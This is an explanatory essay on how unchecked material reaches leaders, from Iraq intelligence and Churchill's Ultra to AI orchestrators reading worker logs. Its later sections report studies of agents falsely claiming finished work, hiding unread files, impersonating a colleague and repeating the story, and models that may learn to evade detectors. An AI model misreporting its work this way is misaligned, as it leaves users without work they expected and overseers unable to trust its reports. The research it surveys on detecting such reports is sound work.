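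About 30 inspectors general face a different risk, because the head of their agency, not the President, appoints them. They include the inspectors at the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Court left open whether a president can remove such an official directly. The answer may hardly matter in practice, because the commissioners who appoint these inspectors probably now serve at the President's pleasure, so a president can pressure them to remove an inspector. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld the job protection of its governors on the same day.

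The eight inspectors' case resumed after the ruling. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a decision on the law without a trial, and scheduled a conference for late August. At the end of the year, courts were still working out how far the ruling reaches. In November a federal appeals court heard argument over members of two small government boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). As of December 2026, the notice rule for inspectors general is still law. If a president ignores it again, a judge will probably say so, but an inspector who sues is unlikely to get the job back.

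## Stovepiping: when unchecked material reaches the top

Stovepiping sends unchecked material straight to a leader who believes it. By contrast, an inspector general's staff check a complaint before the head of the agency has to decide anything. The name comes from the pipe that carries smoke from a stove up through the roof without letting it into the rooms on the way.

People also call units "stovepipes" when they report upwards but share nothing with each other, as American intelligence agencies often did before the attacks of 11 September 2001. This isolation can let unchecked material reach the top, because neighbouring units have no chance to criticise it, but an isolated unit may still vet its own reports carefully.

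### How analysts vet a report

After the 2001 attacks, the Czech intelligence service told American agencies that Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague that April. If this was true, Iraq might have helped plan the attacks.

Analysts who receive a report like this ask who the source is, how the source could know, whether the source's earlier reports were right, and what the source might gain by lying. They then look for confirmation from someone who didn't get the story from the same source. The Czech interior minister stood by the report but was relying on the same service, so the minister's support wasn't independent confirmation.

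Analysts also compare the report with other evidence. Investigators found that someone had used Atta's mobile phone in Florida on several days around the supposed meeting, and no record of Atta leaving the United States. This made the meeting unlikely but not impossible, since he could have lent someone the phone and travelled under another name.

Finally, analysts say how sure they are. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008) records a February 2007 hearing at which Thomas Gimble, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, said that in 2002 the agencies thought nobody could verify the meeting and had some doubts about the source. This is much weaker than saying the meeting never happened, which Gimble said became clear only later. The Czech service didn't give up on its source until 2006.

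Since 2007 a directive has required American intelligence analysts to describe in writing how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider other explanations. A leader who reads only the raw report doesn't get any of that analysis.

### Why most flagged reports are false

Vetting matters most when true reports are rare. Suppose 1,000 raw reports arrive and only 20 are true. A good first reader passes on 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. That makes 18 true reports and 98 false ones, so 84% of the reports passed on are false.

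Now suppose a second reader, just as good, checks the 116 flagged reports independently.

| | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raw reports | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one reading | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| After a second, independent check | 16 | 10 | 62% |

The second check raises the share of true reports from 16% to 62% and loses only two more true ones. But it does this only if the second reader makes different mistakes from the first. If half of the 98 false reports that passed the first check come from a skilled liar whom both readers believe, about 54 false reports survive the second check, and only 23% of the surviving reports are true.

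Staff can also lose the benefit of a second check if they skip it and instead pick the 20 flagged reports that best match what the leader already suspects. If false reports match the suspicion as easily as true ones, only about three of the 20 will be true, compared with about 12 of 20 reports that passed both checks. The leader can't tell the two lists apart, because each contains 20 plausible reports that a competent reader flagged.

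The real result may be worse, because people who invent reports often know what the leader suspects. In the speech *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, Rockefeller (2008), chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described how the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, used defectors to feed American officials false stories meant to convince Washington that Iraq had banned weapons and links to terrorists.

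The assumption that 20 of the 1,000 reports are true matters as much as the checks, and in practice it is usually a guess. If 200 were true, 69% of the flags would be right after a single reading. Two honest people can therefore read the same reports and disagree because they started with different guesses. An analyst who is sure two groups would never work together will dismiss reports that deserve a closer look. The dispute over Iraq and al-Qaeda was partly of this kind.

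### Churchill and Ultra

Winston Churchill distrusted digests. In August 1940, soon after becoming prime minister, he asked to see "authentic documents in their original form" instead of reports that the intelligence staffs had sifted. From that autumn, the head of the secret service sent him a daily selection of Ultra, the intelligence that British codebreakers obtained from German messages.

Churchill benefited greatly from reading decoded messages himself. In March 1941 they showed that Germany had ordered armoured divisions from the Balkans to southern Poland when Yugoslavia joined its alliance, and had halted the move after a coup in Belgrade. Churchill concluded that Hitler intended to attack the Soviet Union, and he sent Stalin a warning in April. The committee that assessed intelligence for the British government didn't firmly agree until June, shortly before the invasion.

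Because Churchill read the messages himself, he was also a good person to complain to. In October 1941 four of the codebreakers, including the mathematician Alan Turing, wrote to him directly because they couldn't get enough clerks and typists through the usual channels. Churchill ordered his staff to give them what they needed with extreme priority. The skip-level channel worked very well here. The request was easy to check, and granting it would have cost little even if the codebreakers had exaggerated.

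Churchill's generals had more reason to resent Ultra. In early May 1941 the codebreakers read a report to Berlin by General Paulus, whom the German high command had sent to North Africa to look into General Rommel's campaign. Paulus described Rommel's troops as exhausted and short of supplies. Churchill had already sent a convoy of tanks to General Wavell, the British commander in the Middle East, and he now pressed Wavell to attack quickly. Many of the tanks needed work before they could fight in the desert, and their crews had little time to train. Wavell attacked in mid-June, lost about 90 tanks in three days and had to retreat. Churchill replaced him within a week.

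Paulus's report was genuine but incomplete. The high command wanted to restrain Rommel, and German commanders asking for supplies had strong reason to sound desperate. The report also covered only the German side's troubles, while Wavell knew the state of his own tanks. A staff officer vetting the message would have considered both sides' condition before anyone drew a conclusion about the next battle.

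Ultra wasn't the only reason for the defeat, since Churchill pushed his commanders to attack throughout the war. Expert readers could also be misled. In the spring of 1941, decoded messages showed that Rommel had orders to wait for reinforcements, and the British were unprepared when he ignored them and attacked.

### The Pentagon's briefing on Iraq and al-Qaeda

The best-documented case of stovepiping comes from the months before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Pentagon's policy office, led by Douglas Feith, advised Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. It wasn't an intelligence agency, but its staff could read intelligence reports, and some thought the agencies were missing links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, the group behind the 2001 attacks.

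They had some evidence that officials were holding facts back. *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, describes how an analyst on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) came across an item early in 2002 in a CIA report from 1998. According to the item, al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, had asked for and received training from an Iraqi service. She urged military intelligence to circulate it more widely. By her account, a senior analyst there replied that this would be "playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz", meaning Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz. He also called the item old and asked how she knew it was true. It was fair to ask whether the item was true, but the chance that Wolfowitz would welcome it was a bad reason to withhold it.

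In July 2002 Wolfowitz asked for the reports to be reread without assuming that a secular dictatorship and religious extremists would never cooperate, and three staff members did the work. On 25 July the same analyst set out 26 points in a memo titled "Iraq and al-Qaida: Making the Case". By 14 August a DIA terrorism specialist had answered every point and disagreed with more than half of them.

By then the three had presented their findings to Rumsfeld, on 8 August, and he had told them to brief George Tenet, the CIA director, which they did on 15 August. Tenet called the briefing useful, but he later told the inspector general's office that he had disagreed with it and had been politely ending the meeting. He had the agencies' analysts meet the policy staff on 20 August. The CIA made minor changes to its report and, according to Gimble, offered to record the remaining disagreements in footnotes.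 The policy staff declined because they didn't think it was their place to footnote an intelligence report.

On 16 September they gave the third version of their briefing to Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff. They did not present the agencies' objections, and Tenet learned of the meeting only about two years later.

| | Rumsfeld, 8 August | Tenet, 15 August | Hadley and Libby, 16 September |
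|---|---|---|---|
| Slide on "fundamental problems" with the agencies' work | Included | Left out | Included |
| Prague meeting in a list of "known" contacts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate slide on the Prague meeting | No | No | Yes |
| Signs that Iraq coordinated with al-Qaeda over the 2001 attacks | "One indication" | "One possible indication" | "Some indications of possible" coordination |

Tenet was best placed to answer the criticism of the agencies, but he was the only one who didn't see it. Feith said the staff removed the slide because it criticized the intelligence agencies. The policy office added that the slide's tone might have distracted Tenet's meeting from the substance, and that the staff openly made part of the same criticism to the analysts on 20 August.

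Gimble's office reviewed all this at the request of two senators and interviewed 72 current and former officials. It found that the work was lawful and that Rumsfeld or Wolfowitz had authorised it, but that it was inappropriate because the staff hadn't made clear how far their conclusions differed from the agencies' consensus, and had in some cases presented those conclusions as intelligence. Gimble told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he was not deciding which side had been right. He said that people who brief leaders on a disputed question should tell them about the dispute, and that the policy staff hadn't.

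The review showed what the staff left out, but not whether the omissions misled Hadley or Libby. Gimble first told the senators that his office had interviewed Hadley, then corrected himself, and the office later confirmed that it had never asked for an interview. Gimble thought, based on the slides, that the staff had presented their claims as facts, but he didn't know what people had said in the room.

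### The policy office's answer

Eric Edelman, who by then had Feith's old job, wrote the reply to the inspector's draft, according to The Washington Times (2007). The reply runs to dozens of pages and makes several good points.

One argument in the office's defence is that leaders are entitled to question experts. Wolfowitz had asked for a critique and told the staff in writing that he didn't want a consensus product. He wanted the two sides "to scrub one another's arguments". Presidents and ministers must decide on fragmentary evidence, and if only an intelligence agency may reread it, nobody outside can catch the agency's mistakes. The office warned that the inspector's finding would discourage people from challenging intelligence.

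The office also argued that the analysts had prejudged part of the question. Many of them reasoned that Iraq's rulers were secular and al-Qaeda's were religious extremists, so the two wouldn't cooperate. But enemies do cooperate against a common foe, and an analyst who assumes they won't will discount reports that might disprove the assumption. This is a dispute about which base rate to start from, and outsiders are often the best people to raise it.

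A unanimous Senate Intelligence Committee report in 2004 found that policymakers' questions had improved the CIA's work, and that some analysts had gone back and found information they had overlooked. Eight of the twelve people at the 20 August meeting spoke to the committee, and all eight said the policy staff had contributed to a frank exchange of opinions.

The office could also point out that Tenet's public statements were quite similar to the briefing. In October 2002 he told the Senate that there was "solid reporting" of senior contacts going back a decade, and that Iraq had reportedly trained al-Qaeda members to use poisons and gases. But the claim about poisons came largely from one prisoner, who later withdrew it. The official channel also passed on a bad report, so it is hard to argue that using that channel would have been enough.

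The office was right that the inspector's choice of words made the finding awkward. The inspector accepted that Rumsfeld was free to assign the work to whomever he liked, so it seems odd to blame the people who did it. Feith called the finding "bizarre", according to Fox News' *Pentagon Defends Pre-Iraq War Intelligence*. It would have been better to blame the officials who ordered the September briefing without asking anyone to present the other side.

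The office's reply is weakest on the main issue. The office argued that Hadley and Libby didn't need to be told about the disagreement because it was "inescapably obvious". They probably did know that the CIA saw few links, but that wouldn't have told them that a specialist had gone through 26 points and rejected more than half, which was the most useful thing the staff had learned since July. The office also said that each version was marked as a draft, but that label doesn't show which claims are in doubt.

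The office was also wrong to maintain that nothing in the briefing referred to cooperation on particular attacks. The office's own reply quotes the finding about Iraqi coordination "specifically related to" the attacks of September 2001. The word "possible" qualified that finding in the two later versions of the briefing but not in the one Rumsfeld saw.

The reasoning had a deeper flaw as well, because it counted a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. One of the briefing's findings was that Iraq and al-Qaeda would keep their relationship secret, with "indications of excellent operational security by both parties". Two groups hiding their ties would leave little evidence, but so would two groups with no ties. Someone who reasons this way can't discover that the theory is wrong.

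### Secret meetings in Rome and Paris

A second episode is closer to pure stovepiping because Pentagon officials gathered the raw material themselves, in meetings with Iranians in 2001 and 2003. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on Intelligence Activities Relating to Iraq* (2008) focused on these meetings and left the briefing to the inspector general. Manucher Ghorbanifar, an Iranian exile who had been a middleman in the Iran-Contra arms scandal of the 1980s, helped arrange the meetings. The CIA shunned him as unreliable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*.

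Rockefeller said that officials passed information from the meetings to the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy staff, without sharing it with the CIA. The most useful thing an intelligence agency can add to a report is often the source's record, which these officials needed. By not sharing the information, they also deprived the agencies of anything true the Iranians had said. The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Senate Intelligence Committee Unveils Final Phase II Reports On Prewar Iraq Intelligence* (2008) lists a further finding that senior defence officials cut short internal investigations of the meetings and ignored advice from their own counterintelligence experts.

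The committee blamed Hadley and Wolfowitz for not keeping the CIA and the State Department properly informed, so two of the most senior people in the government knew about the operation. Rockefeller went too far in calling it "a rogue operation". A leader can stovepipe by choosing whom to leave out, even if no one below disobeys.

The committee approved this report and a companion report on the government's public statements by 10 votes to 5, with two Republicans joining the Democrats. Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that four Republicans complained that the Democrats had refused to examine similar statements by the Clinton administration and hadn't let the officials under review respond. Senator Bond, the committee's vice chairman, called the result "political theatre" in a statement listed by the Senate Intelligence Committee. These complaints are mostly about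 the companion report. They are a good reason to treat its verdicts on public speeches cautiously, but they don't explain why the Pentagon kept the CIA uninformed about Ghorbanifar.

### When a bypass turns into a stovepipe

The Iraq briefing was quite a good bypass until 20 August 2002. Staff who thought the agencies were overlooking something took it to Rumsfeld, Rumsfeld sent them to the head of the CIA, and the experts answered point by point. The agencies corrected some omissions, and the policy staff learned which of their claims the experts rejected. The briefing became a stovepipe on 16 September, when the staff took the same claims to the White House without the experts' answers.

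This would have been easy to correct. The staff could have put the DIA's response beside each of the 26 points, or the White House could have invited a DIA analyst. In his memo of 8 August, Wolfowitz had suggested a session in which each side would argue for its own assessment, but nobody held one for Hadley and Libby.

A leader also needs to know how the staff chose the material. The thirty workers in a skip-level check can tell a leader something about the other thousands because nobody picked them for their opinions. Reports that staff picked to support a case can justify investigating it, but the number of such reports is very weak evidence that the case is true. The leader should ask how many reports the staff read, how many contradicted the case and how many came from the same source.

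A raw report also needs more checking when a mistake in acting on it would do more harm. Churchill could act at once when the codebreakers asked for typists because a mistake would have done little harm. Ordering an attack in the desert and invading Iraq carried greater risks. Still, a leader facing an immediate threat may have to act before the checking is finished.

On the day the inspector's findings came out, Robert Gates, who succeeded Rumsfeld, said that leaders should stay within the established institutions and change them if their intelligence was poor (Miles, 2007, *IG Report*). This is sensible long-term advice, much like that of the management writers who told leaders to look for the fault in the layer that people keep going around. But repairing an institution can take years, and the institutions had failed badly on Iraq. The WMD Commission, which reviewed the agencies' work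 for the President, found that they had believed what they reported about Iraq's weapons and "were simply wrong". A leader who had relied only on vetted reports in 2002 would still have believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Vetting makes bad reports rarer, but it won't reveal a mistake that the vetters share.

### Two disputes from 2025

In July 2025 the CIA published a review of how intelligence agencies had assessed Russian interference in the 2016 American election. The heads of the agencies had attached to the assessment a summary of the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Donald Trump that his political opponents had paid for. According to the review, they did this over the objections of the CIA's own senior managers for Russia, who thought the dossier failed basic standards. The review didn't overturn the assessment's main findings. Trump had appointed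 the CIA's director, who therefore had a political motive to be harsh, but unvetted material did reach the President under the agencies' names.

In the other dispute, vetting still took place but didn't settle the matter. In March 2025 Trump used a 1798 wartime law to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, saying the gang was acting at the direction of Venezuela's government. In April the National Intelligence Council, which pools the agencies' views, judged that the government was probably not directing the gang's activities in the United States. The council warned in its memo that some reports to the contrary came from detainees who might have reasons to lie. It also recorded why FBI analysts partly disagreed.

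Nobody has published what Trump read before he issued the order, so this isn't a proven case of stovepiping. But the memo put the doubts about the sources and the dissenting view on the same pages as the conclusion, which the policy staff had failed to do in September 2002. In May the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's acting head. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics saw a punishment for an unwelcome answer. Analysts who believe the critics will be slower to include objections in future memos.

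## What an AI orchestrator learns from its workers' logs

The White House officials who heard the Iraq briefing didn't get to see the intelligence analysts' response to it. An AI orchestrator, which assigns tasks to worker agents, can often open the full log behind any worker's report. Reading logs takes time and money, so it is worth doing only if reports are often wrong and the errors show up in the logs. Studies from 2026 suggest that both are true.

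### How often worker reports are wrong

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that agents had given to developers on public software projects against the agents' logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

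Of 339 claims that an agent admitted were wrong after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong code repository, so the user never got the change they were waiting for. Agents also misreported what they had seen or done (13%), gave a faulty technical explanation (12%) or credited real work to the wrong file or version (8%). These figures cover only mistakes that users noticed, so subtler kinds may be more common than they suggest.

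In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of false report. They gave twelve models five long review jobs, such as checking a billing service's code for security problems, and made sure each model could hold all the files at once. They counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent still left at least one file unread. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The table gives the results for the eight commercial models.

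| Model | Runs that left a file unread | Of those, falsely claimed a full review | Of those, kept quiet about the gap | Of those, admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
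| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs only) | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Grok's reports rarely contained a false claim but usually omitted the gap, as a manager might leave a cracked weld out of a one-page summary. An orchestrator that checks only for false statements would miss most of the misleading reports.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 77%, but an orchestrator can respond to the admission by sending another worker.

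The 80% figure is probably much too high for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably bring out the behaviour, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The 37% from real projects is a better guide, though it comes from developers who chose to publish their logs.

In a third study, *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate. They asked coding agents to build other agents and checked 61 of their final reports against the logs, the finished product and the feedback the agents had received. Nine reports claimed a completion that these records contradicted. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure, so an orchestrator with little time should check claims of success first.

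Even nine in 61 is a high rate for an orchestrator with many workers. If ten workers report and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one falsely claims completion is about 80%.

### Passing the claim on

The orchestrator may then repeat the false claim to the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions internal evidence that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The quote comes from a review by another model, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. The review doesn't include a rate for the problem. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to study settings with several agents.

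Using more workers doesn't make the final report more honest. In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents in half the runs and forbade them in the other half. Agents that had to delegate got through every file more often. But when a review with subagents was incomplete, the final report was misleading 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher than when they worked alone.

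### The correction is often in the log

A false report does less harm if someone can correct it from the log. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on questions that called for web research or code. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the log before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Usually an agent had received the evidence but never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

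In one run in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. Instead of looking Turner up, the agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An orchestrator that read only those reports would have blamed Turner for the delay, but the log showed that the message had gone to someone else.

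These figures need some caution. Claude annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one, and the researchers haven't measured how often a person would agree with it. In 59% of the 88 runs where human labellers had marked a decisive mistake, Claude's choice of where the trouble began fell within one step of that mistake. The two needn't match exactly, because Claude was looking for the earliest error and the labellers for the decisive one. The runs also come from older systems, and newer models may make better use of what they see. Since every run in the sample failed, the study can't show how often the log of a successful run also contains a line that seems to contradict the right answer, a false alarm that an orchestrator reading logs will also have to deal with.

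A text search of 184 logs, which didn't depend on the AI annotator, found 25 runs that ended with an answer no agent had written. The model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator, and the software around it had printed a final answer anyway, which nobody could tell from the answer alone.

The median error began 18% of the way through the run, but the failure typically appeared much later. An orchestrator that opens the log only after the worker has finished may find the mistake after most of the wasted work is done. In ten runs, the error came from a garbled task description by the agent in charge, so that agent could have found its own mistake in the workers' logs.

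Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief. An orchestrator that finds a contradiction should tell the worker which belief to drop, because "try again" will probably produce the same mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, but nobody reran the tasks with such a reviewer to check.

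Yang and colleagues tested how well an AI reader with both the report and the log can catch false claims. When they asked GPT-6 Astra whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. Their own detector, which checks the report claim by claim for the kinds of error they had catalogued, caught 87%. Of the detector's flags, 91% were correct, compared with 79% for the simple question. The two methods differed in several ways, so the catalogue may not account for the whole gain. Still, an orchestrator will probably learn more by looking for the line in the log that supports each claim than by asking whether the report seems honest.

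### A cord for AI workers

A worker could also report trouble while there is still time to fix it. Many orchestrators fix a worker's instructions and tools at the start and then wait until it finishes or hits an error. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, built a system called POrchestra that gives workers something like Toyota's andon cord. A worker can pause at any point and send the orchestrator a message with three parts:

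- its status, meaning its progress and whatever is blocking it;
- a request for a particular change;
- evidence, meaning the tool outputs that support the request.

The orchestrator can then change the worker's task, tools, background information or number of steps, or stop the worker. If the work continues, the same worker resumes with everything it has learned so far.

In one run, a worker had to find the population of the island that the longest-lived vertebrate is named after, as Wikipedia gave it on 1 January 2021. The worker soon identified the Greenland shark, but its searches kept returning newer population figures. After 26 searches and page readings, it paused, described the problem and asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's archive. In its next step, the worker got 56,081 and rounded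 it to the nearest thousand, as the task required.

To measure how fast workers recover, the researchers took away a worker's access to a tool at a random point in the run. With POrchestra, 92% of runs recovered, with a mean delay of 1.67 steps. They compared this with polling, in which the orchestrator intervenes every 5, 10 or 20 steps whether or not anything is wrong. With polling, a fault goes unaddressed for about half an interval on average, or roughly 2.5, 5 or 10 steps, so an orchestrator would have to poll about every three steps to match POrchestra. More frequent polling made recovery faster and more reliable, but it cost more. On GAIA2, a set of tasks in which circumstances change midway, it could also interrupt workers so much that overall success fell.

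Messages can save more than they cost. They made up about 9% of POrchestra's cost on GAIA2 and about a third on GAIA, an older set of research questions. Its total cost was still lower than that of two rival orchestration systems on both, because workers wasted fewer steps.

The researchers also removed each part of the message in turn. Success on GAIA2 fell every time, and it fell most when the evidence was missing. They ran each version only twice, so the ranking is uncertain, but it makes sense. A worker that says it needs another tool may be right or may have misread an error, and the orchestrator needs the tool output to tell which. The evidence is in effect a few lines of the log chosen by the worker, so the orchestrator gets some raw material without having to read the rest.

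A missing tool is an easy case, however, because the worker can hardly overlook it. In the Greenland run nothing failed outright, and the worker tried 26 times before asking for help. In most of the 95 failed runs, the agents had the contradiction in front of them and did nothing about it. A worker that doesn't realise it is wrong won't pause, so the orchestrator still has to look for those errors itself.

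### When checking is nobody's job

Some errors go unseen because no agent in the team thinks to look for them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Treating 27 of the 28 test patients with sepsis costs $4,000 each, and discharging the one missed case and the 72 healthy patients costs $500 each, which averages $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to miss.

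Teams of agents wrote programs that caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the programs single agents wrote. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the gap was 59 percentage points. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Testing a model alone, or on one team task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team of its copies will behave.

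Another AI read the logs to find out why. On the sepsis task, the teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents, found harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. These three differences accounted for 84% of the average gap. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, the term psychologists use for bystanders who each assume that somebody else will help. Each coder wrote one module, and eight accurate reports of working modules don't show that the whole program works.

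An orchestrator could find this gap in the logs with little effort. If none of the eight logs contains a run of the complete program, nobody tested it. Logs are especially useful for finding such omissions, because workers seldom report what they didn't do. Smyth and colleagues found the unread files the same way.

Appointing a safety lead worked better than giving every agent a safety document. In one version of the sepsis task, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. On average across the models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, while single agents beat that team by 24 points. When the manager also wrote a safety document for everyone, the gain was 32 points. The document alone raised the share by 15 points without making agents test more, probably by making each coder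 more cautious.

Several more obvious remedies did not close the gap, including having agents review each other's work, telling every coder that safety was their personal responsibility, and requiring coders to take any safety concern to the manager. The last of these resembles an andon cord, and it probably failed because coders who never ran the whole program had no concern to report.

The safety lead alone was less reliable on some models and on the news task. On that task, the lead and the document together brought most models within a few points of a single agent, but left Opus 4.6 eight points behind. All the models were Claude models, and the AI that labelled the sepsis logs was given each run's outcome in advance, which may have made it more likely to find neglect in the bad runs.

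### Does the threat of checking work on a worker without memory?

Even a rarely used channel can keep human managers honest if the expected loss from exposure, *pF*, is large enough, but this probably doesn't apply to a worker that keeps no memory between runs.

Suppose 15 of 100 worker reports contain a false claim and the orchestrator checks 20 reports at random. On average it will find three of the false ones. If the reports came from managers who feared for their jobs, the checks might also have prevented most of the other twelve. A worker that starts afresh each time doesn't know about earlier checks and has no job to lose, so the checks don't deter it and the twelve go through. The orchestrator therefore needs to check every claim on which something important depends.

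The orchestrator could warn the worker in its instructions that it will compare the report with the log and send back anything the log doesn't support. This might work, because models respond to instructions about their role, as the safety lead did. But the safety lead had a duty and the authority to carry it out, which is different from a warning. None of these studies tests whether workers report more honestly when they expect a check. Smyth and colleagues suggest that models may overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching, but they didn't measure this.

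Developers could also penalize false reports during training, which changes the model that every later worker runs on. In that case *p* is the chance that the developer's grading catches a false report, and *F* is how heavily it counts against the model. Smyth and colleagues suspect that current training often encourages false reports, because a grader that sees only a confident final report may reward it. They point out that OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that, still claimed a full review in 48% of their incomplete runs. Nobody knows how they would have done without the training, so it may have helped, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. Newer models may be better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less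 likely than its previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task.

Yang and colleagues warn that penalising false reports in training may teach a model to evade an imperfect detector. Their detector misses 13% of false claims, so training against it could reward the model for making more claims of the kind it misses. They suggest instead checking each report as the agent writes it and returning the errors before the agent continues. Nobody has yet tested whether this changes what the agent claims next.

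## How raw logs can overload or mislead an orchestrator

An orchestrator that checks its workers' reports against their logs has far more to read than one that trusts the reports. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that the log of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. A worker's summary is typically 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on Anthropic's guidance to developers.

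### Two million tokens

If twenty workers each produce a 100,000-token log and a 1,000-token report, the logs total 2 million tokens and the reports 20,000, so reading every log means processing a hundred times as much text. The logs may not fit in the orchestrator's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's account of a research system with a 200,000-token window, which is a tenth of the length of those twenty logs.

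An orchestrator could instead read a few logs at random. If exactly one of the twenty reports is false, reading three logs gives it a 15% chance of opening the right one, and it would need to read 18 to reach 90%. Random reading is much better for judging how far to trust the whole batch. If seven reports are false, which is close to the 37% that Yang and colleagues found in real software projects, reading three random logs has a 75% chance of exposing at least one of them, though on average it exposes only one.

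These figures assume that the orchestrator notices every false claim in a log it opens, which is less likely when the log is long. *Anthropic’s Practical Approach to Context Engineering for AI Agents*, from Shi's AI Notebook, reports that in tests on 18 models, recall got worse as the input grew, though not evenly. One reason is that a model weighs each token against the others, and a text twenty times as long contains about 400 times as many pairs.

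Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer support agent that has to diagnose a technical fault with more than 2,000 tokens of order history in its context, when it needs only 50 to 100 of them. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentSys* that agents that kept all their tool output in context completed 44% of short tasks but only 19% of long ones. Longer tasks also have more steps to get wrong, so that gap overstates the harm done by context length alone.

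### Reading everything and still following the majority

An orchestrator can also read all the material and give the wrong parts too much weight. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RI-Bench, a benchmark covering eight models and 12,392 runs. In each run, a senior agent received material from subordinates and could open the original documents. The median run opened every file, so the failures mostly didn't come from unread files.

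One part of the benchmark copied how ICLR, a conference on AI research, chooses papers. An agent acting as area chair read a real submission, four reviews and the authors' reply, then recommended accepting or rejecting it. A second agent, the program chair, had the same files and made the final decision. Three of the reviews were generic and argued against the decision the conference had actually made. The fourth argued for it and cited specific passages.

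With ordinary instructions, 48% of the final decisions followed the generic majority. The share fell to 28% when the instructions listed the agents' duties, such as overriding a recommendation based only on a vote count.

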